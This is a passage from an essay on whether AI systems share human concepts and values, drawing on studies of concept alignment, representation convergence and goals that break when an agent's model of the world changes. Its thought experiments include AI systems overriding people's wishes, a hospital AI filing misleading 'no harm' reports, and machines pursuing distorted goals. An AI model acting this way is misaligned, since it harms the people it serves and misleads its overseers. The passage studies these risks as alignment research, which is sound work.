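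Language models are a partial test of this disagreement. A current model asked about the care home will usually identify what is wrong with the daily announcement, even if it has never read about that exact case. This counts against the claim that only a creature with a human upbringing could follow the word. It doesn't show that a mind can follow the word without any of the concern behind it, because nobody has established whether the models have something like that concern, and they learned from text by people who do have it. Even if the models' use of the word closely matches ours in tests, that match is weakest as evidence about cases where people have hardly begun to use the word, such as pausing a conscious computer program for a century. The system in the care home might also know that visitors would call its conduct cruel and carry on, because it could understand the value without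 holding it.

### The same "ought" for different acts

A thin concept such as "good" or "ought" has little descriptive content, so an outsider has less detail to get wrong. But two communities might use a thin word in the same way to guide their lives and still apply it to different acts.

Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O. When its inhabitants say "water" they refer to that liquid, so they don't contradict us if they say that water isn't H₂O. In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of the story against naturalist moral realism, the view that moral claims describe objective natural facts. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of a naturalist who holds that "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame.

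1. On Earth, that property is maximising happiness.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people praise, blame and argue much as we do, but the property that regulates these practices is conformity to certain strict duties.
3. So "right" refers to one property on Earth and a different one on Moral Twin Earth.
4. So if we call a kind lie right and they say it isn't right, both statements can be true, as with water.
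5. But this looks like a real disagreement, unlike the case of water.

Conclusion: the naturalist's account of what "right" refers to is mistaken.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers naturalists several replies. One is that the example leaves out too much, and the sense of disagreement fades once someone fills in the details. Another combines naturalism about moral judgements with expressivism about the final "ought" before someone acts, so that this "ought" expresses an attitude or plan instead of describing a fact. The two communities could then describe different properties correctly and still disagree about what to do. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend the Moral Twin Earth argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

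In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund takes seriously the possibility that normative words could differ in reference, and examines what follows from it. He restates the problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). It concerns what he calls a word's normative role, which is whatever distinguishes its use from that of words like "square" or "wet".

1. "Ought" has a normative role, which includes guiding action.
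2. That role may not settle which acts the word picks out.
3. So another community could have a word, "ought*", with the same role but for different acts.
4. We could know what we ought to do while they knew equally well what they ought* to do.
5. If we say that there are better reasons to follow "ought", they can say that there are better reasons* to follow "ought*".

Conclusion: nothing seems to favour one side, unless we use words that already belong to it.

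Suppose a superintelligence governs a district, and "good" plays the same part in its planning as in ours. It adopts the plans it judges good, recommends them to others, and drops a plan when it finds a better one. But its word, which we can write as "good*", applies to whatever makes life in the district more predictable.

| What happens | Do people call it good? | Does the system call it good*? |
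|---|---|---|
| Nurses vaccinate the schoolchildren | Yes | Yes: fewer sudden absences |
| Workers repair the flood wall | Yes | Yes |
| A young woman leaves to study abroad | Yes, if she wants to go | No |
| A band plays new music every Saturday | Yes | No |
| A lonely widower eats the same supper at the same time for eleven years | No | Yes |

For several years the system vaccinates children and repairs walls, and people assume that it means what they mean by "good". Then it refuses to sell the young woman a train ticket. It understands what she wants, and it may know that her parents call the trip good. But it also knows that the trip isn't good*, and "good*" is the concept that guides its choices.

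If each word refers to whatever regulates its use, neither side need be mistaken. Her parents speak truly when they call the trip good, and so does the system when it says that the trip isn't good*. On a second view, a word's role in guiding action fixes what it refers to, so the two words must refer to the same thing and at least one side, not necessarily the machine, is applying its word wrongly. Eklund finds it mysterious how such a role could fix reference. He adds that even if it did, another community might have a whole system of normative concepts with no close counterparts to ours, and we could still wonder which system to use. For a thoroughgoing expressivist, each side can call the other mistaken, but doing so takes a stand on what to do.

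Some moral realists want reality itself to favour some acts over others, in addition to there being true statements about what we ought to do. Eklund calls this position ardent realism and presents its holders with a dilemma. If "favoured by reality" is a normative phrase, people who use "ought*" instead of "ought" can have a starred version of it too. If the phrase is purely descriptive, it is unclear why it should settle what to do. Eklund is open to the view that there are facts about what one ought to do and facts about what one ought* to do, but no further fact about which to follow. The question of which to follow might remain, but someone would have to answer it by making a decision. A moral realist who thinks that intelligence leads to goodness therefore has to explain why it would not lead equally well to goodness*.

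A sceptic might say that the system just wants predictability, and that talk of an alternative concept adds nothing. This objection has some force, because the system in the example could have our concept of good and be alien only in acting on a different one. The example is therefore better evidence for a difference in what minds care about than in what they can understand.

### What an AI system's words mean

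When the system prints the word "good", people can't assume that it means good* or good. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, approach this problem with externalism, the view that what a word or thought means depends partly on things outside the speaker. On a well-known externalist theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him, even if a speaker is wrong about most of the facts of his life. For an AI system, the relevant facts include its training history and its surroundings. In one of their cases, a detector of loan defaults becomes a detector of costly defaults, though its output could keep the same label throughout.

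The same reasoning leads to a problem about instructions.

1. What a system's internal states mean depends on facts such as its training history and surroundings.
2. These facts differ from the ones that give human words their meaning.
3. So a system could print our words and mean something else by them.
4. If it has no concept of harm, people can't give it the instruction "do no harm" as they understand it.

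Suppose a superintelligence runs a hospital. Its developers first taught it the word "harm" from cases that doctors had labelled, and later adjusted the system according to complaints. Its "harm" signal now rises only when someone is likely to complain. A man in a coma with no relatives develops bedsores, and the system reports that nobody came to harm. If the doctors' labels still determine what the signal means, the report is false. If complaints now determine it, the report may be a true statement about something else. The wording is the same either way, so an inspector who reads only the reports can't tell which meaning applies. She would have to examine the training history and what makes the signal rise.

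Cappelen and Dever think that people could communicate with a system even if its concepts were alien. One method, bridging, is to find a human concept close enough to the system's concept to play a similar role. For harm, they suggest looking for a concept in the system whose meaning depends on facts about human flourishing. The other method, integration, is to adopt the system's word into human language. But it is easy to adopt a word without understanding it. Anyone can define "gloobish" as "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes" without knowing what the system detects.

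They are fairly optimistic about existing kinds of AI, which they call "fundamentally different, but not alien", since people built these systems to recognise things like stop signs and tumours. They also doubt that such systems have anything like desires, which would make Davidson's method harder to apply. A superintelligence that pursued goals might be easier to interpret in this respect, because its choices would be evidence of what it wanted. The refused train ticket, for example, is better evidence about good* than a thousand reports would be.

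### How far the difference could go

A superintelligence active in human affairs would probably not be completely incomprehensible to us. To run a district or deceive its inhabitants, it would have to keep track of trains, walls and what people expect, and an interpreter could start with these shared subjects. Much of its science might still be beyond us, as general relativity is beyond the nine-year-olds in Nagel's example.

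A mind could coherently differ from ours in a partial but systematic way, and the differences could be concentrated in matters of value. Charity requires agreement about most things, but value judgements are only some of what a mind thinks, so we could agree with it about boats and weather and still disagree widely about how to live. Davidson tried to limit this disagreement in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), where he argued that we can make sense of someone's desires only against a background of values we share. The governor of the district meets that condition fairly easily. People also like predictable trains and can see why someone might want more predictability, so they can understand good* well enough to know that they don't want to live under it.

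## How closely the concepts of present AI systems match ours

Philosophers can argue that a mind might sort the world differently from us, but they can't settle whether the AI systems people build do so. Researchers call the match between a system's concepts and people's concepts **concept alignment**. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave the older worry about a mismatch a formal model in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They argued that a system can't reliably learn what people value without knowing how they see their situation. For example, a pedestrian waiting to cross a busy road might stand in the bike lane because she doesn't know what it is for. An observer who assumes that she does know might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

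### Working backwards from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A standard learner does this in three steps.

1. It considers the values the person might have and gives each possibility a starting probability.
2. For each possibility, it works out how a person with those values would probably act, given how the world really works.
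3. It watches the person and raises the probability of the values that make her actions likely.

In symbols, *R* stands for the person's values, *T* for the real effects of each action, and ∝ for "is proportional to":

P(*R* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *R*, *T*) × P(*R*)

The weak point is *T*. People plan with a simplified picture of their situation, which Rane and colleagues call a construal, and it leaves out things they haven't noticed. Their own learner considers possible construals, *C*, alongside possible values and infers both together:

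P(*R*, *C* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

In their example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers the family bakery to the fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food place. The standard learner is given the information that the door is unlocked and treats Alice as having it too, so it infers that she prefers fast food. The other learner allows for the possibility that she thinks the door is locked. If its data also include her choosing the bakery when the way was clear, it can infer her real preference.

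Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the standard learner's mistake can cost. Let *γ* be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the future counts, *M* the largest possible reward, and *D* the largest gap between what the person expects an action to do and what it really does. The difference in performance between plans based on the two learners is then at most:

*γ* × *M* × *D* / (1 − *γ*)²

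The limit is 90 times *M* × *D* if *γ* is 0.9, and 9,900 times if *γ* is 0.99. The same misunderstanding can therefore cause a far larger loss when a system plans further ahead, although the formula gives only an upper limit and the actual loss may be much smaller.

They tested whether the mistake happens in practice by running both learners on simulated walkers in three small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with gaps. Some walkers noticed the gaps, while others took the blocks for solid wall. In the hard case, the walker preferred pink but missed the gaps. It reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two, where pink seemed out of reach. The standard learner confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the learner that considered construals correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

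One hundred people then watched the same paths and judged whether each walker knew about the gaps and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier cases. Their preference judgements correlated at 0.970 with the construal learner's and at 0.757 with the standard learner's, but four cases are too few for that difference to mean much. The instructions had warned participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the gaps. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this possibility once told of it, but is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves.

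Alice's problem is also closer to missing information than to a different concept, because she would go to the bakery if someone told her about the door. In a follow-up, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a clearer conceptual difference. A young child watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child has seen everything the adult has, but doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume. An observer who ignored this might conclude that a child who grabs the tall glass of juice just likes tall glasses.

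A superintelligence could make this kind of mistake often, because it would know about many options that people have missed. Suppose it discovers that a weed common around a village cures arthritis. Nobody there picks the weed, and if the system assumes that the villagers know about the cure, it will conclude that they don't mind the pain.

"Prerequisite" may be too strong. The standard learner did as well as the other one when the walkers noticed the gaps. A system could also ask Alice which place she prefers, as long as it and Alice meant the same thing by "bakery".

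### Two reasons to expect similar concepts

A puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which Rane and colleagues discuss in the follow-up, casts doubt on even that. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or attached rabbit parts, and Quine argued that the speaker's behaviour fits all of these equally well. In practice, people rarely have this problem with each other, perhaps because the world makes some groupings much more useful than others.

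The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed this idea into the **natural abstraction hypothesis**. According to this hypothesis, many everyday concepts summarise the world in a way that would be useful to a wide range of minds, so very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a rabbit's parts move together, so any mind that wants to predict where the left ear will be in a second benefits from tracking the whole rabbit.

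*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats part of this mathematically. It considers two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden quantities, and gives two conditions that guarantee one agent's quantities can be translated into the other's. To illustrate the conditions, suppose someone tosses a bent coin a thousand times, and the hidden quantity is its bias towards heads.

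- Once you know the bias, the first 500 tosses tell you nothing more about the other 500.
- Either half of the tosses is enough to estimate the bias closely.

If a second agent has its own hidden quantities that fully explain the connection between the two halves, one can work out the bias from them. The result still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell show that no looser conditions would guarantee translation without further assumptions.

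The theorem doesn't show which human concepts meet its conditions. "Rabbit" probably comes close, since a tuft of fur from either end of the animal identifies the species. The concept of a good life fails the second condition, because the evidence that matters can lie in one small part of a life. Most of the life of Kagan's deceived businessman looks just like a happy and successful one, but a single overheard phone call could change our verdict on it. The hypothesis therefore gives better grounds for expecting a shared concept of a rabbit than of a good life.

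The second reason comes from experiments on neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and networks that learn from either may recover the same world behind them. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

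- There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well.
- If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to find it.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on the most tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more.

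### Measuring the similarity

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which gives the input's position in a space with many dimensions. The dimensions differ from one network to another, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

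The scores for agreement between language and vision models rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. This score is about sixteen times the 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects major differences.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and used the similarity that remained to set a new zero point. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a popular measure that compares the whole pattern of distances at once, but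 stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour measure. They conclude that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Networks process an input in layers, and the earlier studies reported the best match among all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues argue that correcting this best match can itself remove the trend. When they compared models at fixed layers instead, larger language models still showed more overall similarity, so they regard the wider convergence as an open question.

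*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement about neighbours collapses on larger sets of pictures, and concluded that networks share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that a larger set also makes the test harder. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a spaniel may be other dogs, but among a million they may all be brown spaniels on grass. When Shi's team let the number of neighbours grow with the set, agreement stayed roughly stable for some kinds of model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found wider agreement by linking all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. But in tests by Shi and colleagues, about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour score.

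Agreement about neighbours is encouraging because grouping things depends on seeing which ones belong together. But these studies compare AI systems with each other, using photographs and captions made by people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They showed models three items at a time from a set of 1,854 objects and asked which was the odd one out, a task that people had already done. Sixty-six dimensions accounted well for the models' choices. People could interpret many of them, such as whether something is an animal, and the objects fell into groups much like those in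 human judgements.

### Animacy in language models

Animacy is the concept nearest to life that researchers have studied closely in language models. It is the distinction we make in thought and language between things we treat as living or acting and things we don't. Animacy differs from the biological concept of life. An oak is as alive as a dog, but we readily say that a dog chased a ball and seldom describe an oak as acting on anything.

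In *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024) gave seven language models tests that had been used on people. In one test, the models chose between sentences such as "Beth scares Roger" and "A carriage scares Roger". GPT-3.5 did as well as people on sentences like these and GPT-4 did better, but on passive sentences the smaller models fell about 20 points short. The test's line between animate and inanimate is odd, since one example accepts "Galileo is concealed by the woman" and rejects "Galileo is concealed by the horse", though a horse is also alive and can block a person from view.

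Another test used stories in which objects behave like people. In 2006, Mante Nieuwland and Jos Van Berkum played such stories to Dutch speakers and measured a brain response that rises when a word doesn't fit. When an apple pie chatted about recipes, the response was strong at first. By the third mention, the pie was no more surprising than a confectioner in the same role. Ranaldi and colleagues gave 60 of these stories to the models and asked them to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings for the objects fell as the stories went on, but only the largest models adapted as fully as people. These ratings are a poor substitute for a brain response, because a model may just be predicting what a reader would say. The models' training data might also have included descriptions of the original experiment.

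A more recent study, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), looked inside the models. It used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for something like a flash or a storm. For each sentence, it compared a model's average score for more than 400 nouns for people with its average for a similar number of nouns for things and events. A model passed this pair if the average for people was higher after "examined" and the average for things and events was higher after "blinded". Four small models (GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B) passed 45 to 50 per cent of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

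Punzo and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a set of connections inside the network that produces the behaviour, using only pairs that the model had passed. They ran the "blinded" sentence again, but made selected connections carry the signals from the "examined" sentence. If *m* is how strongly the model leans towards people, the effect is:

faithfulness = (*m* after the swap − *m* for "blinded") / (*m* for "examined" − *m* for "blinded")

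A score of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the full difference between the two sentences. Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. This circuit contained 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models. Disabling the twenty most important connections brought the score below 0.1 in every model, while disabling random connections did no comparable damage.

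The circuits worked less well on other sentences. On different sentences with the same nouns, three of them were still right at least 70 per cent of the time, but Qwen's was right only 33 per cent of the time. When both the sentences and the answers changed, with names replacing common nouns, the full models were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time and the original circuits only 5 to 52 per cent. The models seem to use partly different circuits for animacy in different contexts, so a correct answer in one kind of sentence is limited evidence of how a model will treat the distinction in another.

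The four models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may work differently. Punzo and colleagues also counted only people as animate, so their results, like the sentence about Galileo and the horse, are mainly about telling people from things. The results provide very little evidence about how a model would classify moss or a virus.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

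An optimist could argue that these results are evidence against the first premise. The more capable models generally matched people more closely, even with the talking apple pie, so a superintelligence might match us more closely still. It would also have strong reason to learn human concepts if it had to deal with people.

Present language models learn mostly from human text, but a later system might learn more from reinforcement or from data it produced itself. The chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that its internal states still reflected many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new compared with human games. They report that four grandmasters got better at solving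 positions based on these concepts after studying examples.

AlphaZero's concepts overlapped with ours, and people could learn at least some of the unfamiliar ones. But the rules of chess make king safety matter to anyone who wants to win, and nothing similar makes loneliness matter to a system that runs a power grid. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A superintelligence would have broad abilities, so this exception might not apply to it. Even then, it could represent loneliness accurately without using the concept to decide anything. A system might also replace its early concepts as it learned more, so a match measured today might not last.

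Unusual cases are a separate problem. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. In their follow-up, Rane and colleagues attribute her death to the car having no concept of crossing the street outside a crosswalk. A test that used only pedestrians at crosswalks would not have revealed the problem.

The same is true of the concept of life. The system that built the algae ponds would easily tell a dog from a ball, and it could learn that an apple pie in a story talks like a person. It might do well on every test described here, because none of them covers whether a warm pond thick with algae is better off than a village.

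Researchers could test models on strange cases that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as whether villagers who are kept warm, fed and permanently sedated are living well. A model that got many such cases right would probably have a good grasp of what people mean by a good life. Many strange cases wouldn't work for this test because people disagree about them. For example, people don't agree on whether a frozen embryo is alive, so a model's answer can't be marked right or wrong.

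## What happens to a goal when the concepts in it are replaced

The system that built the algae ponds had an odd concept of life from the start. A different system could start with an ordinary concept of life and lose it as its model of the world became more accurate. De Blanc calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, it can no longer use the goal to compare plans.

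In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not include them. The agent may predict events in the region better, but it can't tell which plan would keep the region at the right temperature until it has connected its old goal to the new model.

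A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, since a better theory of physics wouldn't change the number on a thermometer. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The agent's builders care about the temperature of the room, and the reading is only a proxy for it. An agent that cared only about the reading could meet its goal by holding a match under the thermometer instead of heating the room.

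### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Suppose the old model has a set of possible states, and *U* gives each of them a value. The agent needs a map, φ, that takes each state in the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *o*, weighted by those probabilities:

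new value of *s* = sum over all *o* of φ(*o* given *s*) × *U*(*o*)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants models with nearly the same structure to match up nearly perfectly, whatever names their states have. He judges a candidate map together with a second map that runs from the old model to the new one:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
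3. Translate the result back into the new model.
4. Measure how far it is from the new model's own prediction.

He applies the same test in the other direction, and also checks whether the two models predict the same observations for the agent. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and adds up the results. A program starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total.

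His worked example is a corridor that the agent believes has four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs of the program gave this map:

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
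| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Only the fifth place corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. The agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible alternative, which is to stop one place short, three steps from the left end, because that is where the agent had expected the right end to be.

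Reaching the right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it has got there. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand at the old third place, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. No place in the longer corridor meets both conditions. De Blanc's map gives the fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. If the programmer had chosen the third place because of a light switch two steps from the left end, the agent would now be unable to reach the switch. The method can't correct this because it compares only the structure of the two models and doesn't consider why anyone wanted the goal.

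Other choices affect the map too. De Blanc gave errors about movement and errors about sight equal weight, and a different weighting might have produced a different map. His program also produced several different maps, and he kept the one with the best score. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models, which would include any model detailed enough to describe a village.

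### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates a goal between two of its own models. A similar gap can exist between a person's model and an AI system's, even if neither model ever changes. John Wentworth described this difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, which takes its name from another researcher's posts. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People care about things like trees, friends and strangers' happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear.
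2. They want these things really to be a certain way. A mother whose son went missing ten years ago wants him to be happy, even if she will never find out.
3. The things people care about are items in their own model of the world, which may be crude or mistaken.
4. An AI system with a better model may have nothing in it that corresponds to them.

Conclusion: it can be unclear what it would mean for the system to give people what they value.

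Wentworth's example of a mistaken item is a ghost. Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be happy, but ghosts don't exist. The system could convince him that she is happy, but he wants her to be happy, not just to believe that she is. Trees are an easier case because even a very different mind would probably find it useful to group them together, as it would with rabbits.

Asking people what they want is of limited help. In another of Wentworth's examples, a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice massacres that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people want massacres to go unreported. It could describe its planned actions instead, but some of these might not fit the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering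 would not have fitted a medieval farmer's.

A system that plans with the person's model may therefore make wrong predictions, but if it uses its own model, the things the person values may be undefined. This problem is less serious for instrumental goals. A woman who thinks that bad air causes cholera wants clean air in her house to keep her children healthy. A system that knows about bacteria can boil the water instead, and she would be grateful if she understood why. The problem is harder when the mistaken or outdated concept is part of what someone wants for its own sake.

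### Life after the vital force

People have already replaced one explanation of life with another. Many biologists and philosophers once thought living things contained a special force. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Vital Signs*, the French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck called it the *pouvoir de la vie*, and the philosopher Henri Bergson wrote of an *élan vital* in 1907. Some evidence supported the idea. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He argued that no machine could do this, since a machine cut in half doesn't rebuild itself. Biochemists later explained growth and heredity without a special force, and most biologists gave up the idea.

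People went on valuing living things after biologists abandoned the idea of a vital force. A farmer who learned that his calf was a chemical system still called the vet when it was sick. This was probably easy because he valued the calf itself, and the vital force was only someone's explanation of how it worked. An agent whose goal refers directly to something in the explanation, such as the vital force, is more vulnerable when that explanation is replaced.

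Suppose engineers in 1890 built a very capable machine and told it to protect whatever contained the vital force. It guards orchards, cattle and people for years. Then it works out biochemistry and finds that nothing contains such a force.

The superintelligence could drop the value. An orchard would then matter no more to it than a heap of gravel. If it had no other goals, it would stop working and no longer protect people. If it also had the job of saving coal, it might shut off the hospital's boilers on a cold night, because nothing in the hospital would matter to it.

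The machine could transfer the value to the closest concept in its new model. The vital force was supposed to explain growth, healing and body heat, and metabolism now explains much of this, so metabolism is a reasonable candidate. People have a metabolism, so they would notice no change at first. But algae have one too, and a machine whose goal was to maximize metabolism might build ponds to grow them. If it chose self-copying genes instead, it would have a reason to protect the smallpox virus, whose genes are also copied.

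Or it could redefine the value by asking what made the things it used to protect worth protecting. People have done something similar with death. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion for death based on the permanent loss of brain function, partly because ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped. A machine that redefined life around experience might treat cattle better than its builders did. It might also decide that a computer simulation of a contented village was as good as the village and took fewer resources to run.

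### Whether values can be carried over

An optimist can reply that a new theory still has to account for the ordinary things the old one described. Astronomers who learned that the Earth goes round the Sun didn't conclude that there was no Sun. *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on the website Arbital, extends this principle to values. In its example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered movement of particles. The essay recommends that they go on valuing warmth, now that they know what it consists of, because their bathwater is as warm as before, rather than despair that warmth isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe.

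A useful test is to ask what someone would value if she had always known the truth. A child who learns early that her grandmother is made of cells doesn't love her any less. By this test, the machine of 1890 should go on protecting orchards, cattle and people, because its builders would probably have given it the same job if it had understood biochemistry from the start.

In a harder case, Arbital describes people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. Once they learn that the two are physically different, they have to decide whether to go on valuing both. Life may be more like this case than like warmth. A cow metabolises, evolves, maintains itself and carries information, so the farmer never had to decide which of these mattered to him, but a system that can separate them has to.

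Arbital offers the principle as advice about what to do by default. It concedes that an agent that erased all its feelings about warmth would be as consistent as one that came to value moving particles, and that neither could persuade the other to change. The optimist's reply therefore shows that an agent can keep its values when its theory changes, but not that a superintelligence would.

The people responsible for the system may also have trouble finding a concept in its model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of a diamond-making machine whose programmers might know exactly what a diamond is but not which part of the machine's model represents diamonds. If the machine rebuilds its model, they may have to find the right part again. Wentworth and Lorell hope their conditions for translating concepts will apply to changes of scientific theory, which would help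 with concepts that meet the conditions.

### What it takes to extend a concept well

When people carry a value over from one theory to another, they seem to find some ways of doing it natural and others absurd. An AI system may not find the same ways natural. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that there may be no true answer about whether some of our concepts still apply after science changes its account of what exists. Whether they apply may depend partly on our dispositions to keep using a concept or give it up. If he is right, a system could know all the science and still have no reason to extend the concept as we would.

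Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself here, compares extending a concept with a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system learns from a limited range of cases and is then applied to others unlike them. Philosophers typically deal with unfamiliar cases by going back and forth between judgements about examples and general principles, revising either when they conflict. Someone might think that medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, find that a principle she holds about suffering rules them out, and then have to give up the judgement or the principle. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single correct way to do this. People may still want it done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that is.

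He separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects a superintelligence to have the capability, because it would be better than people at everything, including philosophy. It could predict how people would extend the concept of "life" after reflection. Getting it to use that extension in its own decisions would be harder. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for the kinds of argument used in philosophy and similar fields. A good score would be evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of disposition.

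The match doesn't have to be exact. Carlsmith imagines a system that values "schmonesty", a version of honesty that it extends in slightly inhuman ways. The system might still be honest in every case that matters. He also thinks borderline cases often matter less. For example, there may be no answer to whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the pattern also lacks much of what people value in ordinary living things.

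This is reassuring only if the ordinary cases remain central to the concept. For the machine that now values metabolism, a warm pond is a central case, while a village is an inefficient source of metabolism. Carlsmith notes that an agent that tries to maximise something is more likely to reach strange cases. A system that only refused to destroy living things would have much less reason to build ponds than one that tried to create as much life as possible.

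Carlsmith's main example of a concept where mistakes could be disastrous is manipulation. A superintelligence could predict how people would react to almost anything it said, so it would constantly have to decide which kinds of influence were acceptable. It couldn't always settle this by asking people, because their answers might depend on how it phrased the question. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of people extending concepts in real situations, and studying how the systems reason when they meet new ones. One reader commented on the essay that philosophers disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, which makes it hard to choose what to teach.

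People outside philosophy disagree about this too. When people stop believing that their ancestors watch over them, some may stop tending the graves, others may keep tending them for the sake of living relatives, and others may decide that honouring the dead means living as they taught. These are versions of the machine's three options. But these people still have to live with their families, who will object if they go too far, while a superintelligence might face no such check.

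### Evidence from trained systems

To test this directly, researchers would train an agent to pursue a goal, replace the way it represents the world, and see what it pursued afterwards. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although some studies come close.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent's preferences in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, calculated from some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others.

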